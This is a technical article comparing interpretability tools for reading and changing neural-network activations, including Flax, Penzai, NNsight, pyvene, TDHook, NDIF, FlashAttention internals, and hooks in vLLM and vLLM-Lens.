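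Flax, a neural-network library for JAX, can return internal values along with the model's output. Flax's *Extracting intermediate values* describes the current method. The model's author writes `self.sow(nnx.Intermediate, 'h', h)` where the value should be saved, and the user wraps the model in `nnx.capture` to get the saved values back with the output. If the same `sow` runs twice, Flax keeps both values, whereas a simple PyTorch hook would overwrite the first. If the user captures a different type of value from the one the author named, `sow` saves nothing and returns False without raising an error.

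For models without `sow` calls, the `method_outputs` option saves the output of every method in every module. Flax's older interface, Linen, has a similar option called `capture_intermediates`. Both options have the same gap as module hooks, so they would miss h in the running example.

`sow` can only read values. A related method, `perturb`, adds a stored number to a value and returns the sum:

```python
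h = self.perturb('h', nnx.relu(self.W1(x)))
return self.W2(h) + h.sum()
```

The stored value is normally zero, so the output doesn't change, but JAX can differentiate with respect to it. The gradient here is (4, 2), which covers both uses of h, whereas PyTorch's backward hook on W2 gave only (3, 1). Flax's guide uses `perturb` for gradients, but a stored value of (5, 0) should also work as an intervention, changing h to (5, 2) and the output to 24. The code has to use the value that `perturb` returns. If it calls `self.perturb('h', h)` on a line of its own, the gradient is zero, as if h had no effect on the output.

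### Penzai's editable models

In Penzai, Johnson's library for JAX, researchers edit the model itself. A Penzai model is a data structure in which nearly every step is a separate layer, including steps such as softmax that PyTorch code usually performs with a function call. Larger parts, such as attention, only pass values between the layers inside them. Models have no branches at run time, so the data structure corresponds one to one with the computation.

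A researcher intervenes by inserting a layer. For example, Penzai's `pz.select` function can find the softmax step inside every attention layer and insert a new layer after it that can read or change the attention pattern. The residual stream between attention and the MLP is just as easy to reach, because each of the two additions in Penzai's transformer block is a `Residual` layer. A layer inserted after the first `Residual` layer changes the stream for everything that follows.

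The edit produces a changed copy and leaves the original model alone, so researchers have no leftover hooks to remove. But if they run the original instead of the copy, they get the unpatched output. Johnson recommends printing the modified model to confirm the edit. Treescope, the companion library, displays the whole structure in a notebook.

Editing the structure also allows changes that are awkward with hooks, such as replacing an MLP with a linear approximation. In a tutorial on Google's Gemma 7B, Johnson uses the library to look for *induction heads*, attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence. Johnson displays attention patterns to find candidates, then disables and patches those heads to confirm that they cause this behavior.

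Penzai can load weights from Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Pythia models, but it runs them in its own implementation of the transformer, so someone has to reimplement each new architecture using Penzai's layers. The same drawback led TransformerLens to change its design.

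## Libraries for expressing interventions

Hooks, traced graphs and compiled graphs all describe the model. A researcher also has to describe the experiment: which value to read or change, in which run, and what to do with the result. With plain hooks, this description is spread over functions, registration calls and dictionaries. An intervention library collects it in one form that is easier for other people to read. Some libraries can also save the description or send it to another computer.

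### One intervention written three ways

Suppose a researcher gives GPT-2 the prompt "The capital of Spain is" and wants to set entries 10 to 12 of the first MLP's output to zero at the token "Spain". Counting from zero, that token is at position 3. Without the code that loads the model, the version with hooks is:

```python
def zero(module, args, output):
    output = output.clone()
    output[:, 3, 10:13] = 0
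    return output

handle = gpt2.transformer.h[0].mlp.register_forward_hook(zero)
logits = gpt2(**inputs).logits
handle.remove()
```

In NNsight, the researcher writes the change as if the value already existed:

```python
with model.trace("The capital of Spain is"):
    model.transformer.h[0].mlp.output[:, 3, 10:13] = 0
    logits = model.output.logits.save()
```

The third version uses pyvene, a library developed mainly at Stanford. It adapts an example from Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *pyvene*, and describes the change in a dictionary:

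```python
config = pv.IntervenableConfig({
    "component": "mlp_output",
    "layer": 0,
    "intervention_type": pv.VanillaIntervention})
wrapped = pv.IntervenableModel(config, model=gpt2)
result = wrapped(
    base=inputs,
    source_representations=torch.zeros(gpt2.config.n_embd),
    subspaces=[10, 11, 12],
    unit_locations={"base": 3})
```

NNsight and pyvene use PyTorch hooks underneath, so all three versions reach the MLP's output the same way. The researcher ends up with a function, a block of code or a configuration, depending on the version.

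### The intervention graph

NNsight originally represented an experiment as a graph that plugs into the model's own graph. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues presented this design at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They write the model's graph as C = (V, A, E):

- V contains *variable nodes*, which are values. Each has one incoming edge and can have many outgoing ones.
- A contains *apply nodes*, which are operations. Each can have many inputs but has one output.
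- E contains the directed edges, each of which connects a value to an operation or an operation to a value.

An intervention has its own values V′, operations A′ and edges E′, plus two sets of edges that connect it to the model. A *getter* edge (v, a′) carries a value from the model to an operation in the intervention. A *setter* edge (v′, a) carries a value from the intervention to an operation in the model.

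In the running example, suppose each operation has a node and a researcher wants to change h from (0, 2) to (5, 2). A getter edge takes h to an operation that replaces its first entry with 5. Each setter edge ends at a single operation, so returning the result to the model takes two of them, one to W2 and one to the sum. With both edges, the block returns 24. With only the edge to W2, it returns 19, as it did with the pre-hook.

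The combined graph must also stay *acyclic*, meaning that no path leads from a node back to itself. To ensure this, the paper requires that for every getter edge (v, a′) and setter edge (v′, a), there is no directed path from a to v or from v′ to a′.

The rule prevents a researcher from writing a later value into an earlier step of the same run. Suppose someone wanted to copy the block's output into the first entry of h. The output is 4 when h is (0, 2), but writing 4 into h would make it (4, 2) and change the output to 14 + 6 = 20. The copy can't be made within the run because the model needs the finished h to compute the output that would be copied into it.

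A second run solves this. The researcher saves the 4 from the first run and writes it into h during a second run on the same input, and the block returns 20. The second run has its own nodes, and edges between the runs lead only from the first to the second, so there is no cycle. A researcher can also use two runs to copy the residual stream from layer 20 into layer 5. NNsight can group such runs in a *session*, where later runs can use values from earlier ones.

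The rule would forbid too much if it applied to every getter and setter in an experiment at once. In the paper's first example, Llama 3.1 8B receives the prompt "The truth is the", and the experiment sets three layer-16 neurons to 10 and saves the final output, which becomes "lie". A path runs through the model from the setter to the getter. This is harmless because a cycle also needs a path through the experiment from the getter to the setter, and the saved output never goes back into the setter.

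In practice, NNsight's apply nodes were PyTorch modules, so users could insert a new h only at the input of W2, which gives 19.

NNsight built the experiment's graph with placeholders, much as torch.fx does. Inside the `with` block, `.output` returned a placeholder, and every operation on it added a node. When the block ended, NNsight attached hooks to the modules the user had referenced, ran the model and executed each part of the graph as its hook fired. To save memory, it deleted each value once no other node needed it, and `.save()` added a node that prevented this deletion. Because the placeholders contained no numbers, the user could not print an activation or test it with an ordinary `if`.

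### Code that waits for the model

NNsight has since dropped the placeholders. NNsight's guide for AI coding agents, from early 2026, describes a design that runs the user's code alongside the model. In the running example, a trace looks like this:

```python
model = NNsight(block)
with model.trace(torch.tensor([1.0, 2.0])):
    before = model.W1.output.save()
    model.W1.output = torch.tensor([5.0, 2.0])
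    result = model.output.save()
```

It works as follows:

1. Before Python runs the indented lines, NNsight extracts their source code and compiles it into a function.
2. It starts the function in a separate thread, which is a second line of execution in the same program. At `model.W1.output` the function has to wait, because W1 hasn't run yet.
3. The model starts on (1, 2). When W1 has computed (−1, 2), a hook passes that tensor to the function, and the model waits.
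4. The function saves (−1, 2), replaces it with (5, 2) and requests the block's output. That doesn't exist yet, so the model continues with (5, 2).
5. The model finishes and a hook passes its output, 24, to the function, which saves it and ends.

The values are now real tensors, so `print` and `if` work normally. NNsight's page for version 0.8.4, released in November 2026, describes the same approach, in which users write ordinary Python and the library runs it interleaved with the model.

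The new design requires users to request values in the order the model computes them. If a user requests layer 5's output and then layer 1's, layer 1 has already run. According to the guide, this can cause a deadlock or an error. The graph allowed two independent reads in either order. Users must request gradients in reverse order, because PyTorch computes them from the output backwards. The ban on writing a later value into an earlier step now follows from the order of execution, because the model has already passed layer 5 by the time layer 20's output is available.

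A researcher can still patch activations between two prompts in a single run by putting both prompts in one batch and writing a separate block of code for each. One block reads layer 5 for the Eiffel Tower prompt, and the other writes that value into layer 5 for the Colosseum prompt. Since both blocks stop at the same layer, the researcher has to add a *barrier*, which makes the second block wait until the first has its value. Without it, Python raises an error because the variable holding the value doesn't exist yet. The two prompts go through the layers together, so the second prompt can receive a value from layer 5 at layer 5 or later, but not earlier.

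A block without its own prompt gets the whole batch, and users can add such a block to read layers out of order. The guide describes these blocks as extra threads on the same batch but elsewhere calls them separate forward passes. An ordinary forward hook that counts its calls would show whether adding a block starts a new pass in a given version.

Some mistakes still raise no error. These two lines look almost the same:

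```python
model.W2.input = torch.tensor([5.0, 2.0])       # block returns 19
model.W2.input[:] = torch.tensor([5.0, 2.0])    # block returns 24
```

The two lines differ in the same way as the two pre-hooks on W2. Only the second line also changes what the sum uses, because it overwrites h in place. As with hooks, users need to clone a saved value before an in-place write.

In text generation, a user can loop over all steps with `tracer.iter[:]`, but this loop has no fixed end. When generation finishes, the loop is still waiting for another step, so NNsight issues a warning and skips all the code after the loop. If that code was supposed to create `final_logits`, printing it normally raises an error. In a notebook, however, `final_logits` may still hold the result of an earlier experiment, and the warning would be the only sign that something went wrong. A loop with a fixed end, such as `tracer.iter[:5]`,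 avoids the problem.

In NNsight, the complete generated text was once hard to access because no module outputs it. The developers first added a blank module to their language-model wrapper and passed the text through it, as a hook point does with activations. According to NDIF's *Releases* (2026), version 0.5.8 introduced `tracer.result`, which returns the result of any method the user traces.

### Sites inside a module's code

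NNsight's `source` feature provides access to many of the functional calls that the original graph left out. When a user accesses `.source` on a module, NNsight rewrites the module's `forward` method so that it can intercept the calls inside. Each call becomes a site with a name based on its text and a number. Following the pattern in the guide, the ReLU in the running example would be `torch_relu_0`:

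```python
model.source.torch_relu_0.output[:] = torch.tensor([5.0, 2.0])
```

This changes h before either W2 or the sum uses it, so the block returns 24. The researcher doesn't have to edit the model's code by hand, trace it symbolically or compile it. Printing `.source` shows the code with the site names beside it, and the researcher can also go into a function that the code calls.

Every site in the guide's examples is a function or method call. A bare `+` or `*` isn't a call, so the addition at the end of the running example probably has no site. The additions that update the residual stream in many transformer layers would probably lack one too. To replace the stream between attention and the MLP, a researcher would still need an in-place write at the next module's input, or a tool that records operators.

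The listing also includes code that doesn't run on a given call. In the guide's GPT-2 example, an `if` statement chooses between two attention functions. Both have site names, but only one runs, so a request for the other cannot succeed.

Like TorchLens, `source` can't show the attention pattern if one built-in function computes all of attention. Dumas acknowledges that nnterp, which is built on NNsight, inherits this limit.

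The site names depend on the exact wording of the model's code. If a developer renames the variable `attn_output` to `out`, the site `attn_output_reshape_0` disappears, and experiments that use it raise an error. If the developer instead adds another `attn_output.reshape` call before the existing one, `attn_output_reshape_0` may refer to the new call, and an old experiment would read a different value without raising an error.

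Even at the right site, a user can save the wrong part of the result. In the guide's listing, the call `attention_interface` returns the output of the heads first and the attention weights second. But a recipe in the same guide, under the heading "Attention Pattern Extraction", saves item 0, which according to the listing is the heads' output, and names it `attn_weights`. The shape would reveal the mistake, since an attention pattern has one row and one column per token, but someone who averaged all the numbers would get a plausible result.

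### Debugging an experiment

The developers of vLLM-Lens, a tool for using probes and steering vectors on very large models, found intervention graphs hard to debug. This is a reasonable complaint about the original NNsight, because the user's code only built a graph and the user could not see a wrong number until the graph had run. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues partly addressed this by having NNsight first run the model on fake tensors. This catches an attempt to change entry 800 of a 768-entry vector, but not a change to the wrong entry within the vector.

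The redesign helps with much of this. Users can print real values in the middle of a trace. NNsight also rebuilds error messages so that they point to the relevant line of the user's own code. For example, requesting `h[100]` in a 12-layer model raises an ordinary `IndexError` at the line that contains the request.

But the code still runs somewhere other than where the user wrote it, and the guide says debugging "can be tricky" for this reason. The vLLM-Lens developers compared their tool with NNsight 0.6.3, which already had the new design. They may have been thinking of the older graphs, or they may have found the new version hard to debug too. Better error messages also don't help with mistakes that raise no error, such as using the wrong item from `attention_interface`.

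### Interventions as data in pyvene

NNsight moved from graphs to code, but pyvene represents interventions as data, in a configuration. Wu and colleagues argue that a configuration is easier to share than code. Users can save it with the model and upload both to Hugging Face's public collection for others to download and run.

The configuration may not contain the whole experiment. In the GPT-2 example above, it gives the layer, the component and the type of intervention, but the token position and the three entries are arguments of the later call. A colleague who loads the saved model still needs to know them. Users also write custom interventions as Python classes, and *Introduction to pyvene* (Wu, 2024) lists zeroing activations with a lambda expression, a short Python function. Anyone who reruns such an experiment needs the code as well as the data.

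Readers can also misread a configuration. Wu and colleagues describe position 3 in their example as the third token, but elsewhere in the paper they count from zero, which makes position 3 the fourth token. The intervention therefore affects "Spain", but a reader who relied on the description would think it affects "of".

The format is most useful for experiments that combine several runs. One example uses the base prompt "The capital of Spain is" and two source prompts, "The language of Spain is" and "The capital of Italy is". In *parallel* mode, pyvene takes the residual stream at "language" from one source prompt and at "Italy" from the other, and inserts both into the base prompt at layer 3. In *serial* mode, it inserts the stream from the "language" prompt into the Italy prompt, then copies a later value from that altered run into the base prompt. Both methods put "Italian" among the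 model's top five predictions, which suggests that the inserted activations carried information about both language and Italy, although this is only an illustration on a single prompt.

pyvene also handles recurrent models, which call the same module at every step of a sequence. Wu and colleagues point out that a plain hook would fire at every step, so pyvene keeps a record for each hook and acts only at the chosen one. They wrote in 2024 that earlier libraries failed on such models. NNsight now has its own way to select steps of text generation.

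Some of pyvene's interventions can be trained. Distributed alignment search, for example, looks for a direction in an activation that carries a particular piece of information. It swaps the part of the activation along that direction between two prompts and adjusts the direction until the model's output changes as it should. Wu and colleagues used this method to look for gender in the language model Pythia-6.9B, with sentences such as "Sarah walked because she". If that part of the activation is replaced with the one from a sentence about John, the model should predict "he".

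Ordinary probes trained on the same activations were 100% accurate at almost every layer and position, but the trained interventions worked at far fewer. A probe can therefore find information that the model doesn't use at that point.

### Composed models in TDHook

Most of these examples involve one language model with one input. For systems made of several networks, TDHook represents the data as a *TensorDict*, a dictionary of named tensors. Each network and each interpretability method reads some entries and writes others, so the activations from one method can become the input to the next.

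Poupart adopted getters and setters from NNsight for interventions in TDHook. The user says which values to read or replace, and TDHook registers the hooks and returns placeholders that give access to the values once the model has run. This resembles NNsight's older design more than its current one. TDHook can also stop a run at a chosen layer, and it removes the hooks after the run.

TDHook comes with more than 25 ready-made methods. By Poupart's count, NNsight and pyvene have none, so their users have to write each method or find somebody else's code. Poupart acknowledges that the comparison covers features chosen to highlight TDHook's strengths.

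### Sending an experiment to NDIF

NNsight's first design used a graph partly because its developers wanted to run experiments on remote computers. Running a model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of GPU memory, which few university groups have. NDIF, the National Deep Inference Fabric, keeps large open models loaded on shared hardware and runs experiments that researchers send in.

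To show the need for this, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 papers on the internals of open transformer models, taken from the 411 works cited in a 2024 survey of the field. They recorded the largest model in each paper and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40%, though open models with much higher scores were available.

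The survey also compared the sizes of the models that researchers studied with those of newly released models. The median released model was 2.7 times as large in 2019 and 2020, and 10.3 times as large in 2024. The survey calls this a growing gap, but the ratio reached 67.7 in one of the years between, so the gap did not grow steadily. The survey can't show why researchers chose small models. Some may have lacked hardware, as the survey suggests, but others may have preferred a model that earlier work had already partly explained.

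Researchers can run experiments on a remote model in several ways. Petals, a network of volunteers' computers, can send activations to the researcher, who changes them and sends them back. This is slow because activations are large. Anthropic's Garcon sent the researcher's code to the model instead, but running arbitrary code on a shared machine is unsafe, so each user needed a separate copy of the model.

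NDIF avoided both problems with the intervention graph. NNsight converted the graph to JSON, a text format for data, and sent it to the server. The server could check every operation in the graph against a list of permitted ones, run the experiment where the model was hosted, and return only the values the user had saved. Users had no direct access to the weights, so one user's experiment could not change the model for others.

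To run a trace remotely, a user only has to add `remote=True`. As the forum post *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference* points out, this makes it easy to develop an experiment on a small Llama model and then switch to one with 70 billion parameters. Currently, the server runs the user's own code and returns the output of `print` statements as log messages. Running the code this way is more convenient than using a graph, but restricting what Python code can do is harder than checking a list of operations.

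A remote run can fail silently if the user creates an empty list before the trace and appends activations to it inside the trace, because the server fills its own copy and the local list stays empty. The user has to create the list inside the trace and save it there. A remote session sends all of an experiment's runs in one request, so the user waits in the queue only once.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed loading and activation patching for the libraries on a researcher's own hardware, using a batch of 32 prompts. The table also includes baukit, a small set of tools for reading and editing activations.

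| Library | Loading Llama 3.1 8B | Patching Llama 3.1 8B | Patching GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 4.5 s | 0.352 s | 0.073 s |
| pyvene | 5.7 s | 0.348 s | 0.074 s |
| TransformerLens | 20.6 s | 0.332 s | 0.205 s |
| NNsight | 6.0 s | 0.335 s | 0.073 s |

The paper concludes that, apart from TransformerLens' slow loading, speed gives little reason to prefer one library over another. This holds for Llama, but on GPT-2 XL TransformerLens also took nearly three times as long to patch. The measurements predate NNsight's redesign and TransformerLens 3, so either library may perform differently now.

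NDIF saves time mainly because the model is already loaded. For Llama 3.1 70B, loading took 43.6 seconds on the researchers' own node, while setup took 0.7 seconds on NDIF. Patching was slower on NDIF, at 2.37 seconds compared with 1.99. At these speeds, a researcher who has the hardware to run the model locally would save time overall with NDIF only for up to roughly 110 patches. The paper reports "runtime improvements" from NDIF for models above 3 billion parameters, but patching was slower on NDIF for all eight models tested, which ranged in size.

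NDIF also handled requests for the same model one after another. In a test with up to 100 simulated users, the median response time rose roughly linearly with the number of users. NDIF was about as fast as Petals for ordinary runs and much faster for patching, because it could calculate the result on the server without sending activations back and forth.

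## Fused operations and fast inference engines

All the tools described so far need the value they read to exist in memory, and most need Python to run their code at the right moment. Fast implementations of language models can violate both requirements. They merge operations into a single GPU program, so the intermediate values never reach the GPU's main memory, and they replay recorded GPU work without running the model's Python code. The most important missing value for interpretability is the attention pattern.

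### Attention weights that are never stored

A GPU has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster memory on the chip. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) reports that the main memory of Nvidia's A100 holds 40 to 80 gigabytes and transfers up to 2 terabytes per second. The on-chip memory holds 192 kilobytes for each of the 108 processors and transfers an estimated 19 terabytes per second. Ordinary attention code writes all the scores to main memory, reads them back to apply softmax, writes the attention pattern, and reads that back to mix the value vectors. According to *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025), this traffic, not the arithmetic, is the main bottleneck.

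FlashAttention does the whole calculation in one kernel. It loads keys and values in blocks that fit on the chip and updates a running result after each block. Softmax makes this difficult, because each weight is e^score divided by a sum over all positions, and the kernel doesn't know that sum until it reaches the last block. So for each query it keeps three running quantities:

- m, the highest score so far
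- ℓ, the sum of e^(score − m) so far
- o, the output so far, before division by ℓ

If a new block contains a higher score, the kernel multiplies the old ℓ and o by e^(old m − new m) to put them on the new scale.

Suppose a query has scores of 0 and ln 3 for two positions with value vectors v1 and v2, and each block holds one position:

| Step | m | ℓ | o |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 0 | 1 | v1 |
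| Rescale for the new highest score | ln 3 | 1/3 | v1/3 |
| Add the second block | ln 3 | 4/3 | v1/3 + v2 |

Dividing o by ℓ gives 0.25 v1 + 0.75 v2, the same as ordinary softmax. But the kernel never computed 0.25 or 0.75 as separate numbers. Each position entered the calculation with a temporary weight of 1, and the rescaling and final division then combined v1 and v2 in the correct proportions.

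(Anyone coding this from Dao's paper should note that its printed update rule inverts the rescaling factor. With these scores, the rule as printed would give 2.25 v1 + 0.75 v2. The other side of the same equation has the correct factor.)

The kernel writes the output to main memory along with one more number per query, L = m + ln ℓ, which here is ln 4. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, that is 1,000 extra numbers per head instead of a million attention weights. *FlashAttention* (2022) includes a proof that the method computes attention exactly, although rounding can differ. In language models, the kernel also skips blocks in which every key comes after the query, which make up about half of the score blocks for a long sequence.

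A researcher generally can't recover the attention weights from the output. If v1 = v2, the output is the same whatever the weights are. Value vectors are rarely identical, but a long prompt can have more unknown weights than there are equations to solve for them. A head with 128-entry value vectors gives 129 equations, one for each entry and one because the weights sum to 1, while a 1,000-token prompt has up to 1,000 unknown weights.

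The queries and keys determine the weights. Each weight equals e^(score − L), which gives e^(0 − ln 4) = 0.25 and e^(ln 3 − ln 4) = 0.75. FlashAttention recomputes the weights from the queries and keys when it calculates gradients. A researcher who can read the queries and keys after the model has added any position information can also recompute the weights, without replacing the fast kernel.

Changing the pattern takes one more step, because there is no stored pattern to overwrite. If the model calls the output projection as a module, the researcher can calculate the new mixture from the value vectors and write it to that projection's input. With equal weights, for example, the new mixture would be 0.5 v1 + 0.5 v2.

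### Switching to plain attention

Most researchers switch to a slower implementation instead. Hugging Face calls it *eager attention*, and it computes the scores, the softmax and the weighted sum of the values as separate operations. Eager attention is a different setting from eager execution, which can also call a fused attention kernel.

nnterp can show attention patterns only if the user turns on `enable_attention_probs`, which requires eager attention, as Dumas explains. TransformerBridge also uses eager attention so that its hooks can return the pattern.

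But the researcher then inspects a different run from the one users get. By default, Transformers uses SDPA, PyTorch's built-in attention function, according to Hugging Face's *Attention backends*. On Nvidia GPUs, SDPA selects the fastest kernel available, so knowing that a paper used SDPA isn't enough to tell which kernel ran.

TransformerLens' tests have the same gap. Before they compare parts of the bridge with Hugging Face's model, the adapters for Gemma 2, OLMo 2 and several other families switch that model to eager attention. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package* describes the two kinds of attention as mathematically equivalent with small numerical differences. A passing test shows that the bridge matches Hugging Face's eager version, but the default version could still differ slightly from both.

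Some changes made for inspection can alter a model's values by more than rounding error. The original OLMo model can *clamp* its queries, keys and values, replacing any entry beyond a set limit with the limit itself. It does this in place, which conflicts with PyTorch's backward hooks, so TransformerLens' adapter skips the clamping. With a limit of 100, a query entry of 130 would become 100 in the original model but stay at 130 in TransformerLens. According to TransformerLens, the limits are typically 100 or more and rarely have any effect, but a researcher studying unusually large activations would still want to check whether any exceed the limit.

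Switching from SDPA to eager attention can also break the attention mask, which specifies the positions a token may attend to. SDPA accepts a mask of True and False values, but eager attention adds the mask to the scores, so it needs 0 for allowed positions and minus infinity for forbidden ones. If a researcher passes a True/False mask to eager attention, PyTorch adds 1 to the allowed scores and 0 to the forbidden ones. For example, if the scores are 0 and ln 3 and the second position is forbidden, the weights should be 1 and 0 but come out as about 0.48 and 0.52.

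A researcher who wants to keep the default kernel can register a custom attention function with Transformers. The function receives the queries, keys, values and mask, so it can calculate and save the attention pattern, then pass the same inputs to the usual SDPA function to produce the output. The researcher also has to register a mask function under the same name. Otherwise, Transformers creates no mask, and Hugging Face warns that the model can silently lose its restrictions on which positions it attends to.

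A researcher can test how much the choice of attention implementation affects a particular experiment by running the same prompts under each one. Calling `set_attn_implementation` switches a loaded model between them.

### Joined projections and stacked experts

Model authors also merge weight matrices for speed, and many models compute queries, keys and values with a single linear layer. A forward hook on this layer receives one long vector, and the researcher has to know how to divide it. The adapters in TransformerLens show that models arrange it differently:

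| Model family | Order within the joined vector |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | All queries, then all keys, then all values |
| GPT-NeoX | Query, key and value for head 0, then for head 1, and so on |
| CodeGen | Four groups, each with queries, then values, then keys |
| GPTBigCode | All queries, then one key and one value that every head shares |

Suppose a GPT-NeoX model had two heads with one number per vector. The joined output would be (q0, k0, v0, q1, k1, v1). Code written for GPT-2 would cut this into thirds and return (q0, k0) as the queries. The shape would be right, so PyTorch would raise no error. In CodeGen, someone who assumes the usual order within each group would mistake the values for keys.

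A researcher can easily test the split by computing attention by hand from the queries, keys and values, including any position information, and comparing the result with the input to the output projection. A wrong split would almost certainly give a different result. Once the split is right, a hook can also change the queries alone by copying the joined vector and overwriting only their part. For OpenELM, Apple's family of open models, TransformerBridge doesn't split the joined vector and has no separate hook points for queries, keys and values.

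Mixture-of-experts models lose more hook points when their operations are fused. OLMoE has 64 expert MLPs in a layer and uses eight of them for each token. These experts could be 64 separate modules, each with its own hooks, but Hugging Face's code now stacks their weights into large tensors. The tensor `down_proj` holds the last matrix of every expert. The public Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models store 128 experts the same way.

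A researcher can still read expert 17's weights as `down_proj[17]`, but the expert has no module of its own to hook for activations. Setting that slice to zero disables the expert, because OLMoE's experts have no biases. The change affects every token until the researcher restores the weights. The model still routes some tokens to expert 17, so those tokens get output from one fewer expert than they would if expert 17 were removed from the choice. Patching expert 17's activation on a single prompt requires a tool that can reach function calls inside the module, such as NNsight's `source`, and code to find the rows that belong to that expert.

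### A residual stream in two parts

*Inference engines* such as vLLM and SGLang, which often serve many users at once, have their own code for popular models. That code may divide the work differently from Hugging Face's.

In vLLM's code for Llama, one fused operation adds a component's output to the residual stream and normalizes the result for the next component. Each layer therefore returns two tensors, its MLP output and the residual stream before that output is added. If the MLP output is (1, 2) and the stream is (5, 1), the residual stream after the layer is their sum, (6, 3). A hook that saves only the first tensor gets (1, 2), which has the right shape but is missing everything the earlier layers added.

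Steering works with either tensor. If a researcher adds (1, 0) to one of them, the next layer's sum is (7, 3), as intended, but adding it to both would double the effect. Patching requires changing both tensors. Writing the desired stream (4, 4) over the first tensor alone produces (4, 4) + (5, 1) = (9, 5), so the researcher also has to set the other tensor to zero. Other models in vLLM may return their outputs in a different form, so it helps to print what a layer returns before writing a hook for it.

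### CUDA graphs and hooks that don't run

Starting each kernel from Python takes time, and for a small batch the GPU may finish its work before the next instruction arrives. *CUDA graphs*, a feature of Nvidia's GPU software, avoid this delay by letting the engine record a series of kernels once and later replay the whole series.

Replaying a recorded graph runs no Python code. NVIDIA's *Numerical Errors* lists print statements, conditionals and changes to variables on the CPU among what a replay skips. A hook that appends activations to a list therefore adds an entry when the engine records the graph and none afterwards.

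A replay can still run the hook's tensor operations. Suppose the hook adds a steering vector multiplied by `strength`, an ordinary Python number that is 2 during recording. Every replay adds the vector at strength 2, even if the researcher later sets `strength` to 10 or removes the hook. To keep the strength adjustable, the researcher can store it in a GPU tensor and overwrite that tensor's contents between runs. This works because every replay reads from the same memory addresses, as vLLM's debugging guide explains.

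The fixed addresses can also corrupt saved activations. A tensor that a hook saved during recording still points to the same memory, but each replay overwrites that memory, and the engine may reuse it for an unrelated value later in the run. The researcher would need to include a step in the recording that copies the tensor to separate memory, and read the copy before the next replay.

Other users' requests can affect whether a hook runs. vLLM can record the whole model as one CUDA graph, record it in pieces, or use no graph. According to vLLM's *CUDA Graphs*, some settings let the engine switch between these modes depending on what each batch contains. A hook could therefore run in a test with one prompt but not when the server is handling many requests.

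Engines once used CUDA graphs mainly for generation, where each step is short, so prompts were safer to study than generated text in this respect. LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026) reports that SGLang now uses CUDA graphs by default for processing prompts too. SGLang records the work in segments without compiling it, so it builds the graphs 3.8 to 5.2 times as fast as its compiled alternative does.

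vLLM also compiles models with its own compiler, built from parts of torch.compile, and saves the compiled code on disk for later runs. Its guide gives settings for turning off each part:

| Setting | What it turns off |
|---|---|
| `--enforce-eager` | Compilation and CUDA graphs |
| `-cc.cudagraph_mode=NONE` | CUDA graphs only |
| `-cc.mode=0` | Compilation only |
| `-cc.backend=eager` | TorchInductor, which generates the fused kernels |

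The first setting is the safest for hooks. If a researcher turns off only CUDA graphs, the model is still compiled and may ignore hooks added after capture. PyTorch's guards on hooks may not prevent this, because vLLM is built on the assumption that it can safely drop the compiler's guards. None of these settings restores the attention pattern, because the model can still call a fused attention kernel without compilation or CUDA graphs.

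### Reading activations from vLLM

vLLM can save hidden states without any hooks, using machinery built for *speculative decoding*. In this technique, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them, which is faster than generating each token with the large model. Some draft models take the large model's hidden states as input, so vLLM already had a way to pass them along. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, describes a dummy draft model that receives the hidden states and does nothing except store them in the memory that vLLM normally uses for keys and values. Another component then writes them to disk.

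The amount of data is one reason for this design. Four layers of Qwen3-8B produce 268 megabytes of hidden states for a prompt of about 8,000 tokens. vLLM already manages memory on this scale for keys and values, which, like hidden states, have one entry per token at each layer.

vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* saved hidden states only for the prompt when it first appeared in version 0.18.0, but it now has an option to include generated tokens. The user has to turn off chunked prefill, which processes a long prompt in pieces. The feature can supply data for a probe, but it can't steer or patch the model because it only reads the chosen layers.

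Other projects capture more sites. ProjectDMX's capture tool, DMI, also records queries, keys, values, MLP inputs and outputs, and normalization layers. On Qwen3-4B, vLLM's feature captured 37 tensors per request, while DMI's hooks fired about 438 times per forward pass and collected about 13 times as much data per token. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* acknowledges that neither tool can read the attention pattern without changing the attention kernel.

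*vLLM Hook v0* (Ko and Chen, 2026) presents an IBM plug-in meant to let vLLM support steering and methods that detect adversarial prompts from attention patterns. Users control the plug-in through a configuration file. On the project's page, *vLLM Hook*, IBM objects to vLLM's own extraction because it loads a draft model, which leaves less memory for keys and values.

### How vLLM-Lens works

vLLM-Lens can both read and steer the residual stream in vLLM. Alan Cooney developed it, and the code is in a UK government repository on GitHub. It is a plug-in that intervenes at three points, which *vLLM-Lens* describes:

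1. **The request.** The user adds an argument such as `output_residual_stream` or `apply_steering_vectors` to an ordinary generation call. The plug-in sets up PyTorch hooks if they aren't there yet and sends any steering vectors to vLLM's worker processes, usually one per GPU.
2. **The forward pass.** The hooks read or change the residual stream for the requests that asked for it. The plug-in moves captured activations to the computer's main memory and compresses them without loss.
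3. **The response.** Before the answer goes back to the user, the plug-in collects the activations and attaches them. It removes some at the end, because vLLM often runs a few tokens further than it needs to.

The hardest part is keeping track of which tokens belong to which request during the forward pass. vLLM combines tokens from different requests into one batch, and the mixture changes from step to step. If request A has five tokens in the batch, B has three and C has one, vLLM joins them into nine rows and stores the boundaries, (0, 5, 8, 9), along with the identity of each request. If steering is turned on only for B, the plug-in adds the vector to rows 5, 6 and 7. A simple hook that changed its whole input would steer A and C too.

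Code written for Hugging Face models can also select the wrong values under this layout. In those models, `output[:, 3]` means the fourth token of every prompt. Here, each token has its own row and there is no separate dimension for prompts, so the same expression means the fourth entry of every token's vector. Setting it to zero would slightly damage all the requests instead of removing one token's activation.

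Large models need several GPUs. Under *tensor parallelism*, the GPUs split each layer's matrices between them. Suppose two GPUs split W2 from the running example, with h set to (5, 2). One GPU holds the first entry and computes 3·5 = 15, and the other computes 1·2 = 2. They then add their results in a step called all-reduce, after which both have 17. In a transformer, the residual stream is identical on every GPU after this step, so vLLM-Lens captures it from only one. It has to apply steering on all of them, or their copies would differ.

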